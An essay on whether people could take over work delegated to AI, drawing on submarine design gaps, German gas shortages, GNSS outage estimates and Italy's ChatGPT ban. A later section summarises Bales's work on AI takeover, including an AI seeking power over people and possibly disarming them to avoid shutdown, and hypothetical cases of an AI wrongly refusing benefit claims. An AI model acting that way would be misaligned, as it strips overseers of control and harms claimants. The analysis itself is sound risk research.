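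When a submarine yard has to save money, which skills it keeps matters as well as how many people. About a tenth of the technical skills in submarine design take ten years of experience to develop, and some hardly exist outside the industry. The yard can more safely lose people whose skills are common or quick to teach.

RAND also worried about what work the spare designers would do. They could improve the current submarine or design ones that nobody would build, but RAND doubted that this would preserve their skills as well as a real project. Its cheapest option was to start the next design early, in 2009, and spread the same work over 20 years. This would save a further 17% at Electric Boat and 22% at Newport News, but parts of the design might be out of date by the time the submarine went to sea.

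The Navy's own engineers, who check designs and develop some components, also needed support. *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* (Schank, Arena and colleagues, 2007), a summary of the same research, estimates that this cost $30 million to $35 million a year at one naval design centre.

### Britain's Astute submarines

Britain had already been through such a gap. After it designed the Vanguard submarines in the 1980s, it did not sign a contract for the next class, the Astute, until 1997. By then employment at the Barrow shipyard had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. *Learning from Experience* (2011), RAND's review of the programme, reports that both the Ministry of Defence and the company had badly underestimated the gap's effects. By 2009 the Astute contract was £1.35 billion, or 53%, over its original price, and the first submarine was 57 months late.

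A small reserve might have been much cheaper. Schank, Riposo and colleagues estimated in *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base* (2005) that Britain could preserve its design skills with about 200 people, at perhaps £15 million a year. Some specialties would need only a few people, while marine engineering and systems engineering would need around two dozen each. Designing a whole submarine takes far more people, but this group could train them. Keeping the group for ten years would have cost about £150 million, so preventing a ninth of the overrun would have covered the cost.

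Nobody can say whether it would have, because the gap was one of several problems. The Barrow yard changed owners repeatedly, and its new design software took far more work than expected. Construction started before the design was ready, and inflation was higher than the contract assumed. Schank and colleagues warned that the effect of the gap would be difficult to separate from the effects of the others.

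### Enough expertise to judge the work

The ministry had also cut the staff it kept at the shipyard to check design and construction, from about 50 during the Vanguard programme to four for the Astute, under a policy it called "eyes on, hands off". The extent of the trouble emerged only in 2002, when the Astute programme was already more than three years late. Keeping the other 46 overseers would have cost about £3.5 million a year, assuming £75,000 each, the cost per person of the proposed design core. The ministry later raised the number to about 30.

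RAND advised the ministry to be an "intelligent customer", able to understand the consequences of its decisions. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), applies the same idea to companies that run nuclear sites. A licence condition, which ONR's *LC 36* explains to inspectors, requires these companies to maintain adequate resources. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) sets out how inspectors should assess whether a company has enough expertise of its own when it hires contractors.

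The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a company to keep enough knowledge and experience in its organisation to control and oversee nuclear safety at all times. Some of these experts can be contractors who work inside the organisation. ONR also expects the company to have enough qualified people to define contractors' work and supervise it on site. The company therefore can't hand over a job so completely that nobody on its side could tell whether the contractor had done it properly.

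An office could treat its AI as a contractor and employ ten experts to check samples of its decisions. They would cost $600,000 a year, a third as much as the 30 extra clerks. They might notice that the AI was wrongly refusing claims, which an office with no experts could miss for months. But ten people can decide only 200 claims a day. If every competent clerk could train two recruits in six weeks, an office starting with only these ten would need 18 weeks to reach 150 clerks. It would fail the fallback test by a wide margin, though it could still rebuild.

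### Cheaper reserves

*Rotation* means people who mainly do other jobs take regular turns at the work delegated to AI. If 150 employees each spend one day a week deciding claims, the office pays for the equivalent of 30 full-time clerks, or $1.8 million a year. In an outage it can call on all 150. Employing that many people only as a reserve would cost $9 million a year. Their other work would stop while they covered the outage, so rotation suits people whose usual work can wait.

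One day a week may be too little practice. In Park and colleagues' simulation, a 20% practice rule left people with less than a third of full capability. Similar work is not always a good substitute for practice. Both American submarine shipyards told RAND that designers who spend more than a year supporting existing submarines begin to lose their proficiency at designing new ones.

A *shared reserve* divides the cost among organisations that are unlikely to need it at the same time. Suppose ten benefits offices would each need 30 more clerks to work without AI. Separate reserves would take 300 clerks and cost $18 million a year. A national pool of 60 clerks would cost $3.6 million a year and could cover any two offices. If each office has a 2% yearly chance of losing its AI, independently of the others, the chance that three or more lose theirs in the same year is less than 0.1%. If all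 ten rent the same model, there is a 2% yearly chance that they all lose it at once, which would leave eight offices without enough clerks, and a failure across the whole economy would be worse.

The same limitation applies to submarine designers. Schank and colleagues thought Britain could save money by sharing designers with the United States, though it would lose some independence. This would work only if the two countries ran out of design work at different times, and in 2005 neither had a new submarine about to start. Britain had been luckier in 2003, when Electric Boat's design work on the American Virginia class was winding down and about 100 of its designers and managers helped rescue the Astute.

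*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes rules for systems that divide work among AI agents and people. Such a system would normally give each task to whoever can do it best or most cheaply, but the paper suggests occasionally giving people tasks that would otherwise go to an AI, accepting a little inefficiency to maintain their skills. People who judge the AI's work could also have to write down their reasons or list what might go wrong, so that they don't approve it without thinking.

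For junior staff, the system would track what each person can do and choose tasks just beyond it. The AI would help at first, for example with a template, and then gradually help less. This is meant to prevent never-skilling, which is a risk because the simple, repetitive tasks that juniors learn from are likely to be the first an organisation automates.

Tomašev and colleagues describe this scheme but do not test it or say how many tasks people would need. In the benefits office, giving each of 150 clerks 20 claims a week uses only 6% of the 50,000 claims that arrive, but a fifth of the clerks' time. A manager who looked only at the share of claims could underestimate the time required. Giving clerks simple claims, where mistakes are easy to correct, protects claimants but leaves the clerks out of practice on difficult ones.

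### Why a careful firm can lose

Suppose two companies bid to decide claims for the government, and each can do the work for $20 million a year. One adds $1.8 million for 30 reserve clerks, which makes its bid 9% higher. The government can see the difference in price much more easily than the difference in fallback, so it may choose the cheaper company. If the chance of a long withdrawal is 2% each year, there is an 82% chance that none happens in the first ten years. By then the company with the reserve may have lost its customers or dismissed the clerks.

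The cheaper company may even be right about its own interests. If claimants would bear $90 million of the $100 million loss, the company would lose only $10 million, so the reserve pays for itself only if the yearly probability of the loss exceeds 18%. Between 1.8% and 18%, the clerks are worth their cost to society but not to the company. Limited liability has a similar effect, because a company with $10 million in assets can't lose much more than that, however much harm it causes.

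Tomašev and colleagues expect the same pressure in markets where AI agents compete for work, since an agent that skips expensive safety checks can be faster and cheaper. They propose a "safety floor", a check that nobody may skip for certain kinds of task, such as financial transactions. A legal minimum for human fallback would work in much the same way. If every competitor has to keep a reserve, none gains by going without. The law would have to require realistic drills, or companies could comply most cheaply with an untested plan. It also wouldn't bind competitors in other countries.

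Where the government is the customer, it can put the reserve in the contract. It could require every bidder to include 30 trained clerks, then pay for them as a separate item and test them without warning. It would need its own experts to judge the results. It would also have to consider what happens if the supplier fails anyway, because a supplier that expects to be rescued has less reason to pay for a reserve. The Astute contract had a maximum price, which was meant to leave the risk with the company, but the ministry needed the submarines, and in 2003 it removed the limit and added about £430 million.

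Insurers could charge less to firms that keep reserve staff who can take over. An insurer that fully covers a 2% yearly chance of a $100 million loss has to charge at least $2 million a year. If 30 reserve clerks would prevent the loss and the insurer lowers the premium accordingly, the firm saves more than the $1.8 million it pays them. This works only if the firm is liable for the harm to claimants, since otherwise it has little reason to insure against it, and if the insurer can check that the clerks can do the job. If many of the insurer's customers use the same model, one outage could produce claims from all of them at once, so the insurer may refuse to cover that risk or limit what it pays. Insurance also pays only after the harm has happened, which is little help to someone who needs a benefit payment to buy food this week.

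## Measuring fallback across a whole economy

Even if every hospital, bank and benefits office in a country passed its own fallback test, the country could still fail to cope with losing AI everywhere at once, because each of them takes the test while everyone else's AI is working. Economists have estimated the effects of a whole country losing something it relies on, such as Russian gas or satellite navigation. Some have also studied the month in 2023 when Italy blocked ChatGPT.

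### Two insurers, one agency

Suppose two insurers use AI to settle claims. Without it, each would need 40 experts to provide minimum service, but each employs only 25. Both have a contract with the same agency, which can send 20 experts in total at short notice.

| Who loses the AI | Experts at insurer A | Experts at insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 25 + 15 = 40, pass | Not needed |
| Only B | Not needed | 25 + 15 = 40, pass |
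| Both, and the agency divides its people equally | 25 + 10 = 35, fail | 25 + 10 = 35, fail |
| Both, and the agency serves A first | 25 + 15 = 40, pass | 25 + 5 = 30, fail |

A regulator who tests the two insurers on different days passes both. If both lose their AI at the same time, however, they are 30 experts short in total, and the agency has only 20. In general, the shared reserve has to cover the combined shortfall of all the organisations that might lose their AI at the same time. To check this, the regulator needs the names of the people each firm is counting on, since one retired expert may be on several lists.

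The agency is most likely to run short if both insurers rent the same AI model.

One organisation's failure can also stop another that passed its own fallback test. An insurer's experts can settle a claim by hand only if the hospital sends the medical records and the bank makes the payment. If a service needs ten such functions, and each independently has a 95% chance of working without AI, the chance that all ten work is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

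If the ten functions always succeed or fail together, the chance that all ten work rises to 95%. A shared weakness can therefore make a chain of functions less likely to break, but it's dangerous for organisations that plan to borrow staff from each other.

### Why spending is a poor guide to dependence

A simple way to estimate how much an economy depends on something is to look at how much people spend on it. *Hulten's theorem*, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, gives the conditions under which this works. Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, explains it for an economy where no buyer or seller can influence prices. If an industry becomes slightly less efficient, then

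fall in total output (%) = industry's sales as a share of GDP × fall in its efficiency (%)

Oil sales are normally about 2% of GDP. If oil producers get 1% less oil from the same workers and equipment, total output falls by 0.02%, however hard oil is to replace.

This works because buyers keep buying oil until one more barrel is worth only what it costs. The price therefore shows what they would lose with one barrel fewer, but not what they would lose with no oil at all.

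The difference could be very large for AI. Suppose the invented benefits office pays $500,000 a year for its AI system, and a failed fallback would cost $100 million. Applying the theorem to a complete loss of the system would give a cost of $500,000, 1/200 of the actual cost. If the provider halved its price, the office would appear half as dependent, even though its work had not changed.

When an input is hard to replace, a shortage raises its price so much that total spending on it rises. Oil sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, so a further cut of the same size then did four times as much damage. Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi extended the theorem to large shocks by accounting for this rise. According to Baqaee, the original version would have understated the damage from the oil shocks roughly threefold.

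How much the damage grows depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily users replace one input with others. If the elasticity is 0.5, users cut their relative use of an input by about 5% when its relative price rises 10%. If the elasticity is zero, they can't replace the input at all, and a shortage of it leaves other inputs idle. In *The Power of Substitution*, Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) calculate what happens when an economy loses 20% of its gas.

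| Elasticity of substitution | Fall in output if gas is 1% of all inputs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 0.2% |

Even a little flexibility prevents most of the loss. If gas makes up 2% of inputs instead of 1%, the loss rises to 4.5% at an elasticity of 0.05 but stays at 20% at an elasticity of zero.

### The forecast for German gas

These calculations mattered in March 2022, when Germany had to consider losing Russian gas, which had recently supplied about 55% of the gas it used. In *What if?*, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) assumed that Germany could replace only a little of it from abroad and would be short of half its gas. Power stations could save 20% of the country's gas by burning coal instead, and everyone else would have to manage with 30% less in total.

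They predicted that output would be 0.5% to 3% lower over the following year. The loss was below 1% in their most detailed model and 2.2% in a simpler one that assumed, as a precaution, an elasticity of only 0.1.

For a quick estimate, economists can use the version of Hulten's theorem for large shocks:

Δ log *Y* ≈ (*s* + ½Δ*s*) × Δ log *m*

Here *Y* is the country's total spending adjusted for prices, *m* is gas imports, *s* is the share of spending that goes to gas imports, and Δ*s* is the rise in that share. If imports fall by 30% and their share rises from 1.2% to 4.8%, the loss is about 1%. Without the Δ*s* term it would be about 0.4%.

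Many people in Germany thought these estimates were far too low. The chancellor, Olaf Scholz, called such modelling irresponsible, and studies paid for by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6% to 12%. Critics feared a cascade, in which a gas shortage would mean less glass, then fewer bottles, less medicine and worse hospital care.

### What happened in Germany

Russia sharply cut its gas deliveries in June 2022 and shut off the main pipeline at the end of August. From July to the following March, Germans used about 20% less gas than in previous years. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20%, but industrial production as a whole fell only slightly. Moll and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the forecast, found no substantial cascade. GDP shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated.

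Trade helped prevent a cascade. A company that couldn't make ammonia without gas could often import the ammonia, so its customers still got what they needed. An engineer looking at one factory may correctly conclude that nothing can replace gas there, but the country as a whole has more options.

Krebs and Weber (2025), in *The Green Transformation and the Costs of Market Fundamentalism*, argue that the damage was much greater. Germany was recovering from the pandemic and should have grown quickly, so flat GDP still meant a loss. They find that output in the year from April 2022 was 4.1% below what five German research institutes had forecast that spring. Measured against the central bank's December 2021 forecast, the loss is slightly over 5%. Average real wages also fell by 4% in 2022, the largest drop since records began in 1950.

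This is a fair objection to judging the forecast by GDP alone. But Krebs and Weber's figure includes the effects of everything that followed the invasion, such as uncertainty and the central bank's response to inflation. Neither side is neutral, since Krebs had predicted a loss of up to 12%. Even the 5% estimate is below the critics' predicted range, while 4.1% is above Bachmann and colleagues' range.

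Germany also never faced the shortage that the forecast assumed. The government bought gas abroad at almost any price, and net imports rose slightly in 2022. Russian deliveries continued for five months after the end of March. Moll and colleagues calculate that Germany could have managed without that gas, finishing the winter with its stores about 25% full instead of 65%.

### Why losing AI could be different

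Germany reduced its gas use by a fifth, whereas an organisation whose AI is withdrawn loses all of it. The simple equation behind the gas estimates shows how much this matters. With an elasticity of 0.1 and an input that makes up 1% of the total, it gives these losses:

| Share of the input lost | Fall in output |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 67% |
| 100% | 100% |

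The last row can't be right for AI, because people produced a great deal before they had it. The equation gives zero because it doesn't allow for people doing the work without AI. To correct this, an economist would have to add people's fallback capacity to the model, which requires already knowing how much of the work they could do.

Elasticities are also larger over longer periods. A factory probably can't convert a glass furnace from gas to oil overnight, but at least one German firm eventually made the switch. An elasticity estimated over a year is therefore a poor guide to what a hospital can do by tomorrow. If staff lose their skills while the AI is working, the elasticity falls, so an old estimate may be too optimistic.

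Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, points out that these models assume people can still see from prices what to save. German factories used less gas because prices were high. A benefits office doesn't charge claimants, so it can't discourage the less urgent ones by raising its price.

The economic measure also counts a switch to another company's AI as a success, whether or not people could do the work.

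### A week without satellite navigation

Phones, ambulances, ships and cranes use signals from GPS and similar satellite systems, known together as GNSS. *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (Flytkjær and Sabri, 2023) estimates that losing these signals for a day would cost the UK £1.42 billion, and losing them for a week £7.64 billion.

They also estimate that GNSS is worth £13.6 billion a year to Britain, or about £260 million a week. Losing it for a week would therefore cost about 29 times what it contributes in a week. The benefit estimate compares Britain with a Britain that had never adopted GNSS and had kept using something else, while the loss estimate covers what happens when people who rely on GNSS suddenly have to manage without it. The ratio of loss to benefit gives a rough idea of how far people have abandoned the alternatives.

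| Sector | Benefit in an average week | Loss in a week without GNSS | Loss ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency services | £111 million | £3,534 million | 32 |
| Agriculture | £10 million | £224 million | 22 |
| Road | £109 million | £1,660 million | 15 |
| Aviation | £3.6 million | £4.0 million | 1.1 |
| Finance | £0.03 million | None | 0 |

Aviation does well because aircraft have other ways to navigate, but ambulance and police services would struggle to locate callers and direct their vehicles, so they do badly. Tracking emergency vehicles and staff saves about £110 million a year, but a week without it would cost almost £2 billion in extra staff and slower responses.

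The total loss includes £1.3 billion from automatic port cranes, whose benefits the study didn't value. Without these cranes and some similar losses on the railways, the overall ratio is about 24. Farming's ratio may partly reflect timing, since a bad week for sowing can reduce a whole year's harvest. Even so, economists could calculate the same ratio for AI by dividing the cost of a sudden week without it by what it adds in a normal week. If the ratio rose over the years, it would suggest that people were losing their fallback competence.

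A low figure can result from backup technology rather than human competence. Stock exchanges would lose nothing in a week because they have accurate clocks of their own. The estimated loss to road navigation fell by 16% between the 2017 and 2021 editions of the study, mainly because phones can also work out their position from Wi-Fi and mobile masts. Drivers may have become worse at reading maps in the meantime.

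### What the outage estimates assume

The British study assumes that all satellite navigation fails at once across the whole country. It also assumes that paper maps would help drivers little because they would have so little time to adapt. Sectors that the 2017 edition judged able to cope with a five-day outage are now assumed to cope with seven days, so the total may be too low.

More importantly for fallback, London Economics' *Economic impact to the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (2017), the earlier edition, treats the outage as an isolated event. Inside GNSS's *Answering the Call for a GNSS Back-up* warns that a severe solar storm could disrupt communications and electricity as well as GNSS. An ambulance crew that plans to radio for directions would then lose its fallback too.

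Real disruptions can partly check these estimates. London Economics' *Flying blind* (2024) examined satellite-signal disruptions at two US airports and found no significant difference in delays, diversions or cancellations from the week before. This is consistent with the low estimate for aviation, but it doesn't show whether the estimates for ambulances or ports are right.

The British study also considers a jamming attack at the port of Dover. Experienced drivers who know the area would carry on as usual, but tourists might slow down and cause a traffic jam that could leave more than 850 lorries in a queue over 10 kilometres long. Testing the lorry drivers' fallback skills would miss this risk, because even skilled drivers can be held up by other people on the road.

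According to the study, a day's outage at Dover could cost up to £334 million, the full value of the goods that pass through on an average day. This upper limit is very high, since most of the goods would presumably arrive late rather than be lost.

### When Italy blocked ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there until April 28. The block came without warning and applied to one country, so researchers could compare Italians with people elsewhere who still had access.

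Within weeks of Italy's ChatGPT ban, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian software developers' output had fallen by about 50% over the first two business days of the ban. The study covered more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France of GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code.

The 50% is the fall in the share of developers who published a release, a version of a program for others to install, among those who listed an employer or other organisation. That share was only about 2.4% on an average day, and the ban lowered it by about 1.2 percentage points. The same developers showed no significant change on three broader measures of activity, and developers who listed no organisation showed no significant change on any of the four measures. If the ban had no effect and these eight results were independent,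 there would still be about a one-in-three chance of at least one result this significant. The effect also disappeared within days.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at whether each developer did any productive work on a given day. They found no significant overall change in the amount or quality of output, except that Italians resolved fewer reported problems. Experienced developers showed no systematic change. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and projects accepted more of their proposed changes.

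Both papers study the same ban, so the result changed because the researchers used a broader measure and more people, not because developers had become less dependent. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's wrong answers may have been slowing beginners down, or that ChatGPT had been a distraction.

A third study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), covered the whole four weeks. It followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal and found that losing ChatGPT reduced coding activity by 6.4%. Activity fell most among less experienced developers, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky had found over four working days. Developers may be able to finish their current task without help but get stuck on the next one, in which case a short test would miss the problem.

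### Share prices and financial analysts

Investors seemed to expect Italy's ban on ChatGPT to hurt some companies. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that shares in Italian firms whose work ChatGPT could do or assist fell about 9% relative to those of less exposed firms. The total value of Italian shares did not change significantly.

Those shares showed no notable recovery in the two months after ChatGPT returned, though they should have recovered if the 9% reflected only a month of lost productivity. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors may have become worried about future regulation, which has little to do with whether employees could manage without AI.

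The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on financial analysts, and the 9% no longer appears in its summary. During the ban, analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies, and their forecasts became less accurate. These results are better evidence about fallback because they measure people's work. But the study compares analysts who lost ChatGPT with analysts who still had it, so it can't show whether the Italians did worse than they had before ChatGPT existed.

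### Why the ban says little about 2026

ChatGPT had been available for four months when Italy blocked it in 2023. Its users had been doing the same work without it the previous autumn, and few employers could have already dismissed the staff who knew how to do that work unaided. The block would therefore probably have had a modest effect whether or not long reliance on AI destroys skill.

The ban was also easy to get around. Many Italians seem to have used software that hid their location, and developers still had GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. The situation would be very different for an organisation that in 2026 has delegated a whole function to AI for several years and then loses every model it can use. To learn more from the next ban or long outage, researchers would need to know beforehand which functions people had fully delegated and how well people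 used to perform those functions themselves.

### Counting the people who can still do the work

Another approach is to track a country's skills instead of looking at outages. Governments could use scores on tests taken without AI, entry-level hiring, and the ages of people who can still work unaided.

Tests taken without AI measure competence directly, but usually in general subjects. PISA can show that 15-year-olds are getting worse at mathematics, but not whether a country has enough people who can run its power grid without AI. Scores also change for reasons other than AI. The average mathematics score in OECD countries fell by about 15 points between 2018 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. A more useful test would give a random sample of clerks, nurses or engineers a typical day's work without AI and record their speed and errors.

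Entry-level hiring shows how many people have a chance to learn a job. The relative falls in junior employment that Ide cites are warnings about future fallback competence, but they don't show what the remaining juniors learn. A firm could keep hiring at the old rate but teach newcomers only how to check the AI's answers. Hiring can also fall because of a recession, or because the country already has more people in an occupation than it needs.

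The ages of the people who can still do a job without AI show how long a country's present competence might last. Suppose 10,000 people can do the job without AI, and 6,000 of them are between 55 and 65, spread evenly across those ages. If everyone retires at 65 and nobody new learns to do the job without AI, the number falls by 600 a year. A country that needs 5,000 for minimum service would pass today and fail in a little over eight years. If 200 newcomers a year learned to do the job without AI, the country would still have 6,000 people after ten years.

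This calculation requires first testing a sample of each age group, because job titles and birth dates are not enough to tell who can work unaided. An experienced clerk of 60 may have forgotten how to decide a claim without help, and a clerk of 25 may never have learned.

### Could any of these measures give a pass or fail?

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | Pass or fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
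| Spending on AI | Cost of a small loss | Large losses of cheap services | No |
| Production-network model | How losses spread and what replaces the AI | Whether the replacement is a person | Only for output, if someone sets a minimum |
| Estimated cost of an outage | Sudden losses in each sector | Other systems failing at the same time | Only for cost, if someone sets a maximum |
| Results of a national ban | What people really do | Longer outages and deeper reliance | Only for that ban, if someone set a minimum |
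| Unaided work tests | Speed and accuracy | Shared reserves, missing equipment | For a person, but not a country |
| Entry-level hiring | The supply of learners | What they learn | No |
| Age of competent people | How long today's skills will last | Whether people can be found and equipped in time | An approximate date of failure, if someone knows the minimum |

A country passes only if each essential service reaches its own minimum. A total in pounds or dollars is not enough, because a good result in one sector can hide a disaster in another. Britain's stock exchanges could trade through a week without satellite signals, but that would not help someone waiting for an ambulance.

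A government could test this by listing its essential services and identifying which use the same AI provider. It would then run a single exercise in which those services all lose that provider on the same day, with no reserve worker allowed to report to two places. It could still use monetary estimates to decide where to start. Based on the satellite figures, it would start with the emergency services.

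## What passing or failing says about safety

The result of a fallback test is not enough to call a delegation safe or unsafe. A country that passes in every essential service could still suffer serious harm from its AI before anyone switches it off. There may also be little danger in failing the test if the AI is very unlikely to be withdrawn for long, or if the work can wait.

### Harm while the AI is running

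The invented benefits office could pass a fallback test every day while its AI wrongly refuses claims, because it has enough trained clerks to take over if the AI stops. If the AI wrongly refused 1% of claims, or 100 of the 10,000 it decides each day, and nobody noticed for 250 working days, 25,000 people would lose money they were due.

Clerks who do notice a fault may lack the authority to stop the AI. If only head office can suspend the system, even a skilled clerk can do no more than report the fault while it continues. A manager who has the authority but only suspects a fault has good reason to wait for proof. Switching to the clerks would delay most claims and, if the AI turns out to be working properly and the clerks make more mistakes than it does, add wrong decisions too.

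Some harm also happens too quickly for anyone to prevent by taking over. An AI with access to the payment system could send a month's benefits to the wrong accounts in minutes, and the clerks' ability to calculate the correct payments wouldn't get the money back.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the capacity to monitor, constrain and interrupt AI from the capacity to recover after a catastrophe, though they note that the same institutions may support both. Fallback competence is mostly part of the capacity to recover. It also helps with interruption, because people are more willing to switch off a suspect system when they can do its work themselves, but it does not replace limits on what the AI may do without approval.

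### Ability and control

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes two senses of power. People have *power to* when they can do a broad range of things, and *power over* someone else when they can get that person to do what he or she otherwise wouldn't. Fallback competence is power to do a job, and people can have plenty of it while something else has power over them. If a ministry requires clerks to carry out whatever the AI decides, the clerks' ability to decide claims themselves makes no difference to claimants.

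Bales describes three ways in which powerful AI systems could disempower people:

- *domination*, when AI has illegitimate power over them;
- *incapacitation*, when they lose the ability to build good lives, for example to get food and shelter or form social ties;
- *disenfranchisement*, when humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

The fallback test bears most directly on incapacitation and can miss disenfranchisement completely. In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way. Those people might pass every fallback test on Earth and still have no say in most of what happens. Similarly, a country's staff might be able to run every hospital and power station by hand while AI systems set their budgets.

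Power to do things need not come at anyone's expense, unlike power over people, which always does. In Bales's example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and the patients also gain. Similarly, a more capable AI doesn't make the benefits clerks less capable. They lose their skill because the office stops giving them claims to decide, and it could choose to keep doing so.

Bales's paper is about AI systems that actively seize power and deliberately excludes gradual disempowerment. The distinction also applies to ordinary delegation, but Bales's arguments about the likelihood of a takeover do not.

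### The bargaining power of a reserve

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep their influence because institutions can't run without them. A reserve that nobody uses doesn't create that need. If the clerks who decide claims go on strike, payments stop and the government has to negotiate. If the AI decides the claims and the clerks are only a reserve, a strike wouldn't interrupt payments or force the government to negotiate, provided the AI kept working. A country could therefore pass every fallback test while its people lost their influence.

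The best reply is that people who can manage without a system can refuse it. Suppose the benefits office pays $500,000 a year for its AI and the supplier demands $20 million. If the office employs 150 trained clerks, it can refuse and still decide urgent claims the next morning. If it has no trained clerks, refusing would lose it $100 million, so it may well pay. Trained clerks also give the office time to correct mistakes, because it can switch the AI off for a month while it investigates suspicious denials of claims.

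This advantage belongs to whoever controls the reserve. Managers can use the clerks as leverage against the supplier, but the clerks give claimants no leverage over the managers. The managers' leverage also weakens as the AI improves. Once the public expects 10,000 decisions a day, a threat to return to 3,000 is credible for only a few weeks.

It is harder to judge whether fallback competence would give people leverage over an AI system with goals of its own. Bales suggests such a system might seek power over people to use their labour, and to stop them from shutting it down or building a rival. People who could live without the system could more credibly threaten to shut it down. That threat might persuade the system to trade with them, since using force would risk retaliation, but it might equally give the system a reason to disarm them first. Bales leaves open which strategy would serve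 the system better, and adds that a sufficiently capable system might neither need human labour nor fear human anger, in which case fallback competence would give people no leverage.

### Failing without danger

Observatories, insurers and armies employed rooms full of people to calculate by hand before there were electronic computers. Hardly anyone could do that work now, and no catastrophe followed. A society can therefore fail a fallback test for decades without harm. But the machines never all stopped, so the example doesn't show that people would have coped without them.

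Calculators made it safe to lose the fallback skill in ways that AI may not. People own their calculators and can use them without a network. Many firms make them, so anyone can replace a broken one the same day, and no supplier, court or attacker can turn them all off. A doubtful answer is easy to check on another calculator. A benefits office that rents an AI model has almost none of these protections. Running a model on its own computers would give it some of them, but wrong decisions would still be much harder to spot than wrong sums.

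A fail may also mean little if the function can stop safely, as a chemical unit with an automatic shutdown can, or if people could never have performed it. A bank can't train enough clerks to check every card payment for fraud within a second. If its software failed, it could reduce losses by lowering the limit on each payment until the software returned. NATS did something similar when it held aircraft on the ground.

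Failing the test is a reason to find out how likely a long withdrawal of the AI is, how much harm it would do, and whether anything other than human skill would prevent that harm.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

AI can now finish some work so quickly that it isn't obvious what a human fallback would be. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude rewrote about 535,000 lines of Zig in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

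That is almost 49,000 lines a day. Suppose the Rust version is about as long as the original, and a careful reviewer can read 400 lines an hour for eight hours a day. One reviewer would need 167 working days to read it all, and it would take 16 reviewers to keep up with the AI. Writing the code by hand would take far longer.

If the delegated function were "translate Bun in 11 days", people would fail the test, but they would also have failed it before AI existed. The failure also wouldn't matter, because a slower translation wouldn't have seriously harmed anyone. If Claude had become unavailable on the sixth day, Bun's users could have kept using the Zig version.

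The function that matters is keeping the new program working afterwards. A sensible minimum might be to repair a serious security flaw within three days. To test this, a manager could plant a flaw in a copy of the program and ask the engineers to find and fix it without AI. They might know the old program well and still struggle with Rust code that none of them wrote. Even if they needed to understand only a tenth of it, reading that much would take one person about 17 days.

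The old version remains a fallback for a while, but going back gets harder as engineers add features to the new version and other software comes to rely on them. A team working at this speed could lose its fallback within months, even if no engineer forgot anything, because the AI can produce code faster than people can learn it.

### Supervise, stop or rebuild

Since people can't perform every delegated function, a regulator might ask something easier of them.

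| People must be able to | An organisation can pass with | What the easier test gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Supervise the AI | A few experts who can spot its mistakes and have it stopped | Any assurance that the work continues once the AI stops |
| Stop the work safely | Reliable shutdown equipment and someone authorised to use it | The service itself |
| Rebuild the skill in time | A few teachers, good records and a stopgap | The ability to cope if the stopgap fails |

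Supervision is the only one of these that helps while the AI is still running. Ten experts in the benefits office could recheck 200 claims a day. If the AI wrongly refuses 1% of all claims, a day's random sample has an 87% chance of including at least one mistake. If it wrongly refuses 0.1%, the chance is 18% in a day and 63% over a working week. These figures assume that the experts recognise every mistake they see. Shen and Tamkin's trial suggests that people who learn a job with AI may be worse at this. Supervisors may have to do the job regularly to stay good at judging it, in which case this test saves less than it seems to.

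Requiring only that an organisation can stop safely is reasonable when its customers can wait or buy elsewhere. It becomes less reasonable when many organisations rely on stopping as their fallback. One bakery can close for a week without harming anybody because its customers can go to another, but they couldn't if all the city's bakeries closed at once.

Rebuilding takes the longest, so something else has to keep the service going in the meantime. The US Navy's old warheads did this while the government relearned how to make Fogbank. Ten expert clerks could not train enough others before claimants were seriously harmed, but the office would avoid that harm if another AI decided the claims until enough clerks were trained.

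This combination is attractive because it costs far less than a full reserve. The ten experts would supervise the AI in normal times and teach in an emergency. But the arrangement works only if people have reason to trust the second AI and it is available when the first one fails.

### September 3, 2026

On the afternoon of September 3, 2026, several of the best-known AI services had trouble at the same time. *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), an article in the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor, gives the times.

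| Service | Trouble began (Slovenian time) | Trouble ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15:23 | 18:16 |
| Grok | 15:45 | About 17:45 |
| ChatGPT | 16:43 | 18:55 |
| Gemini | 16:45 | 17:15 |

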